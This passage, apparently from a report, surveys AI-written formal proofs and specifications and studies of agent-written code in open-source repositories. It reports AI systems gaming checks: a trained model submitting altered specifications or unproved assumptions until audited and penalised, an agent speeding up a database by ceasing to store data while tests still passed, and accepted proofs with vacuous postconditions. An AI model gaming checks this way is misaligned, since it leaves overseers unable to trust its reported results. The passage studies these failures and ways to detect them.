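A compiler for a typed language would reject most of the invented functions but would usually accept the misplaced conditions and missing transitions. In one example, a device whose connection timer runs out should reset itself if it has never connected before and otherwise log a warning. The generated machine had all the right states and conditions, but it moved to the disconnected state before checking for an earlier connection. A model checker could catch such a mistake if someone had written an invariant about the order, and so could a test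 that lets the timer run out on a new device.

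## Formal specifications and proofs written by AI: project reports and audits

The model checker's result for the tracker covers only one task and two browser windows, while a proof can cover any number of tasks and windows. Agents now write proofs that run to millions of lines. A small program checks each step, but it does not check whether the agent proved what people wanted to know.

### What a proof checker does

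In Lean, an agent writes a program, a statement about the program and a proof of the statement. This is a complete example for a routine that should put numbers in order:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The statement is that for every list `xs`, no number in the output is larger than a number after it. The proof is a single rule from Lean's library. Lean's kernel, the small part that checks proofs, handles it in three steps:

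1. It replaces `sort xs` with its definition, the empty list `[]`.
2. It looks up the rule, which proves that the empty list is in order.
3. It compares what the rule proves with what the statement requires. They match, so it accepts the proof.

If the routine returned `xs` unchanged, the two would not match, and the agent would get an error message to work from. Lean treats the statement as a type and the proof as a value of that type, so a faulty proof is a kind of type error.

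The kernel is right to accept this proof, but the routine is useless because it throws the list away. A specification is vacuous if a program can satisfy it without doing the job. Stronger requirements rule out more of the wrong routines:

| Required of the output | A wrong routine that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In order | Return an empty list |
| In order, as long as the input | Return that many zeros |
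| In order, same values as the input, ignoring repeats | Drop the repeats |
| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | None |

The last requirement leaves only one possible output, because there is only one way to list the same numbers from smallest to largest. It would not be enough for sorting the tracker's tasks by due date, since two tasks due on the same day could swap places each time the page loads. It also permits a routine that tries arrangements one by one until it finds an ordered one, which could take 2.4 quintillion attempts for 20 numbers.

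A statement can also be empty because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a benchmark paper by Cornish and colleagues, in which a model translated a deliberately wrong algebra step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A proof about "every task that is both todo and done" would be worthless for the same reason.

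After the proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, people still have to check the statement it proves, whether the definitions in the proof match the program that runs, and whether the assumptions hold, such as those about how the operating system behaves.

### Accepted proofs that prove very little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often accepted proofs have such gaps. They asked whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification matches the original request. Published verification rates usually cover only the first question.

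Their tests use Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove each routine's postconditions automatically. A postcondition is a condition on the result, which the programmer writes after the word `ensures`. A small example, written out from one of their descriptions, shows a routine that should return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
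}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this because 0 is not negative, although the largest of 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

To find out whether proofs refer to the specification, a script reads the postconditions *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ of each routine. It passes the routine only if

> *n* ≥ 1, and some *E*ᵢ names a predicate or function that the specification defines

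`Max` passes because its postcondition refers to `MaxCorrect`. It would fail if the agent deleted the `ensures` line, even though Dafny would still accept the program.

Vempaty and colleagues first reproduced a pipeline by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each problem in three collections of exercises. The table's two middle columns show shares of the accepted programs, and the other two show shares of all attempts.

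| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Has any postcondition | Names the specification | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had confirmed basic properties of them, such as termination, but not that they gave the right answer. On LiveCodeBench, at least 3,912 of the 9,731 accepted programs did not pass the tests.

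The likely cause is the example in the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original pipeline. The example has no postcondition, only test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks at run time. The 1.9% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the script also rejects meaningful postconditions that don't name a separate definition, such as `ensures r == 2 * x`. The share of programs with no postcondition is more reliable.

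The team's own system, VCG, sends components that fail the script's check back for repair. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) for one collection of Rust exercises failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) for a collection of contest problems. Faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could explain some of these failures.

A direct check of the specifications found more problems. It turns each postcondition into a small program and tests whether that program accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Of the 1,316 contest programs that had a complete proof and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which includes this one and a comparison of the input conditions. Most of the working programs therefore seem to have had faulty specifications. All these results come from one model that Anthropic has since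 replaced, so the problems may be less common now.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

A team can avoid some of these faults by choosing a simple property that applies to many programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with Theorem, a software verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled open-source libraries.

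The properties came from existing tests. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project, runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds large amounts of varied data to one entry point of a library and watches for crashes. It can only sample the possible inputs, since even 16 bytes can take 2¹²⁸ different values. The project turned each test into a statement about the compiled program *P*:

> For every input *b* smaller than 64 MB, *P* exits normally when it runs on *b*.

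A normal exit means no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, another proof language with a small kernel. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. This figure counts only successes, so it doesn't show what share of attempts succeeded. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of targets that it could not prove, so that other teams can attempt the proofs.

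The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

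A few weeks is far less than the 20 person-years that seL4's proof took, but that proof established that the kernel does everything its specification requires. The no-crash property is weaker, since a library that returns wrong answers can satisfy it, and so can a parser that ignores its input. This weakness matters little for existing libraries that already do useful work, but a careless patch could prevent a crash by removing a feature, as agents did to fix layering violations. The project also proved some stronger properties, including that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for its format.

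Anthropic's guarantee applies to a model of a computer that runs one thread at a time on RISC-V, an open processor design, with a fixed amount of memory and no libraries loaded while the program runs. According to OpenNET, the guarantee also excludes hardware faults. The proofs don't directly cover the versions of the verified libraries compiled for x86 or ARM processors, which most servers and phones use.

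### The trusted part of a large proof

Proofs about compiled code don't require anyone to trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that one processor model serves every programming language, whereas proofs about source code need a separate model for each language. But Keles still considers the trusted part very large, because it includes models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, and both need checking.

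Two other projects apply the approach to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an ordinary x86 program under Linux. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about the Signal messenger's unmodified encryption library, compiled for ARM.

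The Signal proofs cover much more than crashes, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Google DeepMind's agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and Lean's kernel had to check each proof against the approved specifications.

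People can ignore the 6.5 million lines if they trust the other 26,000, which is 250 times fewer but still three times the length of the seL4 kernel. Much of this work carries over to the next project, because the definition of an ARM processor does not change with the program.

Keles also points out that reputation and peer review used to protect readers from empty claims. Experts spent years on a system like seL4, and other experts built on it and still found bugs. Nobody can examine the current volume of AI-written proofs that carefully, so Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state the proved properties and the proof's assumptions.

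### Changing the code while the proof still holds

Lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean. Its central property is the round trip:

> For every input *x*, decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how agents made lean-zip faster. Lean rechecked the proof after each change the agents made to the code. If the proof failed, they had to repair it or abandon the change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library. It used more memory, and other highly optimised libraries were still faster.

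The round trip is a good specification for this work because it doesn't depend on how the code is implemented. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed its tests, but an attempt to prove that users can read back what they saved would have failed.

However, a compressor that returns its input unchanged also satisfies the round-trip property. Benchmarks of speed and file size catch that. The property also holds if the compressor and decompressor make the same mistake in implementing the file format, and then no other program could open the files. A proof that the code follows the published standard, like Anthropic's for the Linux kernel, would rule that out.

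Another programmer fuzzed lean-zip to see whether the proofs left any gaps. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results. In 105 million executions, the fuzzer found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find two bugs in places the proofs don't cover. One made denial-of-service attacks possible. The other, according to the programmer's blog, kirancodes.me, was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

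These findings support the prediction that bugs in verified software lie mostly outside the proved part. But they come from only one library, and fuzzing mainly finds crashes, so it would not reveal a proof of the wrong property.

### Cherny's run and Runtime Verification's reply

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK. Claude translated the code into Lean, and sometimes into TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions.

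Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs are real and consider the method an excellent way to find more. They object to the conclusion some readers drew, that anyone can now verify software with a prompt. When Claude reads TypeScript and writes Lean, the Lean code is Claude's interpretation of the program. It might leave out an error path, and every proof would still succeed.

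In one test, researchers asked Claude to write a TLA+ specification of etcd's consensus protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the protocol's original research paper. Its output passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real system.

Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator that follows fixed rules. If such a translator makes a mistake, its developers can fix every case at once by correcting the rule. Microsoft researchers use one to translate parts of the company's cryptographic library from Rust into Lean. Runtime Verification sells verification services, so it benefits if customers think a prompt is not enough, but the etcd result doesn't depend on its opinion.

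A safeguard that takes less work is to test the formal model against the original program, much as Keles would test a proved program against a fast one. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) applies this method to CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Opus 5.5 copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line. Each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tried to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the code that needs checking.

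That project produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways to crash Python or corrupt its memory. Anthropic and Theorem also tested a verified interpreter for part of Python against the standard one. The two gave the same result on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, which leaves about 850 programs where they differed. OpenNET describes these differences as known edge cases.

### What a count of bugs can show

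Cherny's 16 fixes, the hundreds in the OSS-Fuzz libraries and the 418 Python bug reports show that agents can formalise large existing programs and find real faults in them. This evidence holds even if the proofs turn out to be flawed, because a developer can confirm a bug by running the program and watching it fail.

The counts don't show that formalisation found more bugs than a simpler method would have. A strong model that reads code line by line will notice faults whether or not it writes Lean. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find bugs that don't cause crashes, and the simplest methods worked best. To measure what formalisation adds, researchers would give the same model the same code and budget, and have it formalise the code in half the runs and just look for bugs in the other half. They would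 then compare confirmed bugs, false alarms and the hours people spent sorting them.

These projects also do not show that verified software has fewer defects in use. Short, tidy libraries are probably easier to prove correct and probably had fewer bugs to begin with, so comparing the libraries that have complete proofs with those that Claude failed to prove would overstate the benefit of the proofs. It would be better to pick libraries at random, offer proofs and fixes to half of their maintainers, and count the security reports for both halves over the following years.

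### Checking the assumptions and the statement

A program can easily find some faults in a proof. Lean can list every axiom, or unproved assumption, that a theorem depends on, and if an agent used `sorry` anywhere, it appears in that list. Anthropic had agents formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. The finished proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second tool confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Lean's mathematics library.

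A similar comparison can stop an agent from changing the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training a model with rewards for verified programs. An audit compared each submitted specification with a fixed original and looked for unproved assumptions. The model got a penalty for any submission that failed the audit, even if the verifier had accepted the proof. Under this penalty, a 35-billion-parameter model largely stopped trying these shortcuts during training, and audit failures fell to almost zero on two tasks and to 0.4% of submissions on a third.

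These checks work only if a trusted specification already exists. Most software lacks one, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which was stated centuries ago. To test a new specification, a team can introduce a fault into the code and run the proof again. For example, if they make a sorting routine drop its last number, a proof that the output is in order should still succeed, which shows that the specification doesn't require the output to keep every number. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the specification may rule out the fault or the proof may have relied on details of the old code.

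An agent can also search for a wrong program that satisfies the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to fix real software issues and prove the fixes correct, used agents this way and found two such programs in 2,997 audits. In another 3,002 audits, agents looked for a case where the specification contradicted the issue, and found none. The specifications may be good, or the agents may have missed faults. *SWE-Proof* measured how well the audit works on other specifications, which were built in a different way, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

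*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programs in Lean. The audit flagged 80 of the benchmark's reference entries, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted all of the findings. If specialists publish that many faulty references, ordinary development teams will probably make similar mistakes. But models are not reliable enough to replace human reviewers. In a study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, model judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications for Rust programs.

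Some requirements are hard to specify. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that no formal method can check a property that nobody can write as a formula. Others need a more expressive language. For example, checking de Moura's constant-time rule for encryption code requires comparing two runs with different keys, while TLA+ normally checks one run at a time.

If writing specifications becomes most of the work, as Kleppmann expects, teams can save effort by reusing them. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes generators that produce the specification for a whole class of tasks, so people don't have to write one for each program. Similarly, one general statement of the no-crash property covered all 239 entry points. The tracker's forward-only rule has no general version, so someone who knows why the team wants it has to write it for that product and check it again when the product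 changes.

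## What repositories with agent-written code show

The statements in a context file can stop matching the product, as the tracker's forward-only rule can. Public repositories contain thousands of these files next to the code they describe, so researchers can measure how often the two match. Commit histories also show what agents and people did afterwards, but rarely why, so they are weaker evidence about causes than about what happened.

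### Descriptions that mostly match the code

For *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (November 2026) checked 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects. The files made 41,090 path claims, which are statements that name a file or folder, such as a note that the database code is in `src/server/db/`. A program looked for each path and failed to find 2,182 of them (5.3%). Many of these were not mistakes, because the text was giving an example or naming a folder that the build creates. Ghimire reviewed 180 of the missing paths and judged 42% to be real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of

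> 5.3% × 42% ≈ 2.2%

The estimate for README files in the same projects is 3.5%, but it is less precise, and Ghimire and Damian treat the two as similar.

The study also tracked 44,732 claims that were correct when written, following them for a median of 1.7 months. In that time, 2.6% went stale because the path they referred to disappeared. Developers or their agents corrected 61% of the stale claims, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest tended to stay wrong, and at the end of the study they had been out of date for a median of 59 days.

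In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for stale names of functions, libraries and scripts as well as stale paths. They counted a name as stale if it was in the code when the team first committed the context file but was no longer there. They flagged 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%) as stale, and 23.0% of the 356 repositories had at least one. One of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and found that 32 were actually stale. The method also misses names added to a context file in later edits, so the true share could be higher or lower.

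A single outdated passage in a project's documentation can still cause errors. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which a combat specification still referred to data fields that the team had replaced. The agent followed it and sent damage calculations through the outdated code. The result looked correct, and the error surfaced only in testing. Outdated documents caused such conflicts at least twice in that project. Pan warned of the same hazard with old decision records.

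### Rules that the code never followed

Dependency rules, which specify what one part of a program may import from another, were much less accurate than path claims. Ghimire and Damian found 1,645 candidate sentences with a keyword search. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the real rules among them and translated each into a form that a program can check, and Ghimire reviewed every translation. About half of the rules were too vague to check. The remaining 184 came from 115 projects, only about 3% of those in the study.

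Of the 184 rules, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. The program flagged 51, but human reviewers rejected 18 of those, mostly because the check didn't match what the rule meant. Of the 51 flagged rules, 50 were still broken at the end of the study. Only 4 of the remaining 133 were broken later.

The 18% is probably too low, because the checker missed violations in 5 of 40 apparently intact rules. If that sample is typical, about 16 more rules were broken, which would bring the share of broken rules to roughly a quarter.

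In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file. The teams had written down an architecture they wanted but didn't have. One file bans MUI, a library of interface components, with a note that the team is actively removing it. The code had 132 MUI imports when the rule was written and 74 at the end, so the migration was under way. Another file bans Go's `encoding/json` package in business code, but that code had 107 imports of it at both points.

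An agent that reads the second rule and then opens the code may find up to 107 places where the code does the opposite. Ghimire and Damian don't know whether the agent would follow the rule or the existing code, and they propose an experiment to find out. In the meantime, they suggest that teams state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. ArchUnit's frozen rules do something similar for an enforced constraint.

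### Whether agents break the rules more often

To compare agents with people, a researcher first has to work out who wrote each commit. Ghimire and Damian looked for three kinds of trace:

- The commit message names an agent as co-author, says that an agent generated the change, or links to an agent session. This identified 1,332 commits.
- The account that made the commit belongs to an agent, which added 65.
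- The commit came from a pull request whose branch name or other commits point to an agent, which added 331.

They then counted the commits that changed at least one file covered by a rule and checked whether each added a forbidden import:

| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that could have broken a rule | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Confirmed breaks | 5 | 9 |
| Rate | 0.29% | 0.16% |

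The rate for agent-assisted commits is roughly 1.8 times the rate for the rest, but with only 14 breaks in total, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. When Ghimire and Damian compared commits only within the same project, the odds of a break were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2. They estimate that a study would need about 54,000 commits to settle the question.

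Hidden agent work makes the groups look more alike than they are. A developer can switch off the co-author line or commit the agent's work by hand, and some tools never add a line. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, looked at projects with context files and at least one recent commit marked as AI-assisted. In 88% of them, at least one marker came from Claude, which probably says as much about Claude's default settings as about its popularity. The effect on the comparison is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the share of "other" commits that agents really wrote, *a* the agents' rate of rule breaks and *p* the rate for people. The measured rate for other commits is then

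> (1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × *a*

If *c* were a quarter and hidden agents broke rules as often as visible ones, the rate for people would be about 0.11%, and agents would break rules 2.6 times as often as people rather than 1.8 times.

The history also leaves out violations caught before committing. If a linter rejects an import and the agent corrects it in the same session, the commit doesn't show the mistake. The more effective an enforced constraint is, the less trace it leaves in this kind of data. Some of the projects enforce their rules with a linter, so the low break rates may partly reflect enforcement rather than agents following the written rules.

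### Code before and after a rule changes

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, asked whether new code follows a rule more closely after a team adds or rewords it. They collected rule files from 83 open-source projects built with AI editors such as Cursor, and found 1,540 changes to individual rules. They measured compliance for the 160 changes that had relevant commits both before and after, and whose rules a simple script could in principle check. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged whether up to five commits from each period followed the rule. Average compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13%.

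This result and the finding that broken rules stay broken can both hold if new code mostly follows a rule and nobody goes back to fix the old code. Cai and colleagues told the model to judge only the lines that a commit added, while Ghimire and Damian's checker covered all the code a rule applies to.

Something other than the rule text may have caused the rise of 23 percentage points. A team that adopts a new convention may change its habits and its rule file in the same week, and the code would then have changed even without the new rule. Timing could also explain part of the rise. Of 99 developers who answered a survey by Cai and colleagues, 78% said they change rules to correct AI errors. If an unusually bad run of commits prompts the change, the next few commits would probably look better even if the team had done nothing. A comparison with rules that nobody changed over the same period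 would have helped, but the study made none. The projects were also small, and about half had a single contributor.

### Fixes in Python and TypeScript

The company data on fixes in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, July 2026) come from one developer, who is also the paper's first author. The developer worked on the same product for four weeks with Claude Opus and then for four weeks with GLM, a weaker model that ran on the company's own hardware. A commit counted as a fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "issue".

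| Model | Fixes among Python commits | Fixes among TypeScript commits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 46 of 95 (48.4%) | 20 of 48 (41.7%) |
| GLM-5.1 and 5.2 | 198 of 228 (86.8%) | 50 of 79 (63.3%) |

Peng and colleagues state that neither gap between the languages is individually significant. That is clearly right for Opus. For GLM, a standard test on the published counts puts the gap at about 4.6 standard errors, far more than chance would produce if the commits were independent. The commits weren't independent, because they all came from one person and the fixes were in long runs, one of them 58 commits long. The test therefore overstates the certainty, though it is hard to say by how much.

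Peng and colleagues suggest that TypeScript's compiler catches the weaker model's mistakes during the session, before they lead to separate commits. The wider gap for GLM fits this explanation. However, the team ran mypy on the Python code before every push, so both languages had a static type checker and the comparison is not one of typed with untyped code. Python was also used for the backend and TypeScript for the user interface, which may need different amounts of repair.

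The commit messages for the fixes don't strongly suggest type problems either. Only 20 of GLM's 275 fixes mention syntax or type errors, and 29 concern wrong imports or misused libraries. Peng and colleagues classed 196 as logical defects, a category for every fix that matched no other keyword. Some of those may have come from values of the wrong type that caused errors only at run time, but the commit messages don't show how many.

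The choice of model mattered more than the choice of language. Moving from Opus to GLM raised the share of fixes by 38 percentage points in Python and 22 in TypeScript. However, the coding tool changed at the same time, and the developer knew what the study was about.

### Architecture after a project adopts agents

If agents ignored architecture, projects that adopt them should slowly become more tangled. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) tested this in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, comparing 74 Java projects that had started using agents with 77 similar ones that apparently had not. They analysed monthly copies of each project's code, from six months before adoption to six months after, using Arcan, a tool that counts architectural smells. These are warning signs in the dependencies between parts of a program. The most common is a cycle, in which two parts depend on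 each other, directly or through other parts.

They used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in the adopting projects with the change in the others over the same months:

> effect = (after − before) for adopters − (after − before) for the others

The number of smells rose by 1.1% relative to the other projects, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell, by 6.7% in the main estimate. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because the same number of problems in a larger program gives a lower density.

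The finding of no change is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the number of smells runs from a fall of 8% to a rise of 11%, so the data don't rule out smells growing almost as fast as the code. The tool failed on some of the largest projects, so the analysis leaves them out. Six months may be too short for structural damage to show, and Larsen and Moghaddam recommend looking again after a year or more.

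The way the study detected adoption is a bigger problem for the question of constraints. A project counted as an adopter if it had a file such as CLAUDE.md or a commit with an agent as co-author. Many projects therefore entered the study by adding a context file, so the study measured agents and written rules together. All the projects also used Java, whose compiler checks types. Agents without either constraint might have done worse, but the study has no such group.

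### How common the constraints are

Adoption figures show what teams believe or what their tools encourage, not whether the constraint works. GitHub reported that TypeScript became the most used language on its site in August 2025, ahead of Python and JavaScript. The number of TypeScript contributors had grown by 66% in a year, to an estimated 2.6 million. GitHub describes the link with AI as a correlation and also attributes the growth to popular frameworks such as Next.js and Angular, which now create new projects in TypeScript by default. Its other examples of fast-growing languages include Luau, used for Roblox games, and Typst, used for typesetting documents, which people probably didn't choose to constrain coding agents.

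Context files have spread quickly too. In October 2026, Zarzycki found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level of 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories. The share ranged from 13.0% for C projects to 40.8% for TypeScript. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, it was 59.6%.

Almost all of these files contain rules, but few explain them. Zarzycki had language models sort 341,852 statements and found that 74.0% of the instructions give no reason, though the models agreed with each other more than with a human reviewer. Only about one repository in ten cites an incident or other evidence for a rule. The developers Cai and colleagues surveyed rated architectural constraints as highly important, but the rule files in the 83 projects in the study consisted mostly of workflow and formatting rules.

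Architecture decision records, which explain the reasons for decisions, seem to be much less common. Ghimire and Damian call them rare in open source, citing a 2023 study of GitHub. That study predates most coding agents, so it can't show whether teams have since started writing more records for agents to read.

### Careful teams and strict rules

The study that comes closest to linking written rules with better code is Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*. They took open-source projects that had adopted agents as their first AI tool and split them by whether the repository contained any configuration for AI tools, such as a rule file. The table shows the estimated change after adoption, relative to similar projects without agents:

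| Measure | No configuration | Some configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the code | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from static analysis | +24% | +14% |
| Commits per month | +38% | +28% |

The published standard errors are too large to conclude with confidence that a rule file halves the damage. The gap in complexity is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent. The researchers also recorded which projects had configuration at the end of the period, so some teams may have added it after months of using agents.

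Differences between the projects could explain even a larger gap. The projects with configuration were more established, with a median of 174 stars, compared with 55 for those without, and more than four times as many pull requests. They may also have had stricter reviewers and better tests. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that engineering discipline or better models could account for part of the difference, and they offer the result as a hypothesis.

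A made-up example shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose half of all teams are careful and have 10 defects a year, while the rest have 20. Of the careful teams, 80% adopt strict rules, compared with 20% of the others, and the rules do nothing at all. The average number of defects is then

> with strict rules: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12
>
> without them: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 18

The teams with strict rules have a third fewer defects, but all of that difference comes from which teams chose to adopt the rules. Selection bias can also make useful rules look harmful. If teams write rules because their agents keep making mistakes, as most of the surveyed developers said, the projects with the most rules may be the ones that had the most trouble.

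Projects that use one of these constraints also tend to use others. TypeScript projects are about three times as likely as C projects to have a context file, so comparing languages partly means comparing written rules. Controlled experiments with agents use smaller tasks, but they assign the language or the rule, so they can isolate its effect in a way that these repositories can't.

Difference-in-differences controls for stable differences between teams, such as how careful they are, but not for other changes made when a team adopts agents. A new technical lead might introduce agents, a rule file and a stricter type checker in the same month, and a researcher would then attribute their combined effect to whichever one the study measured.
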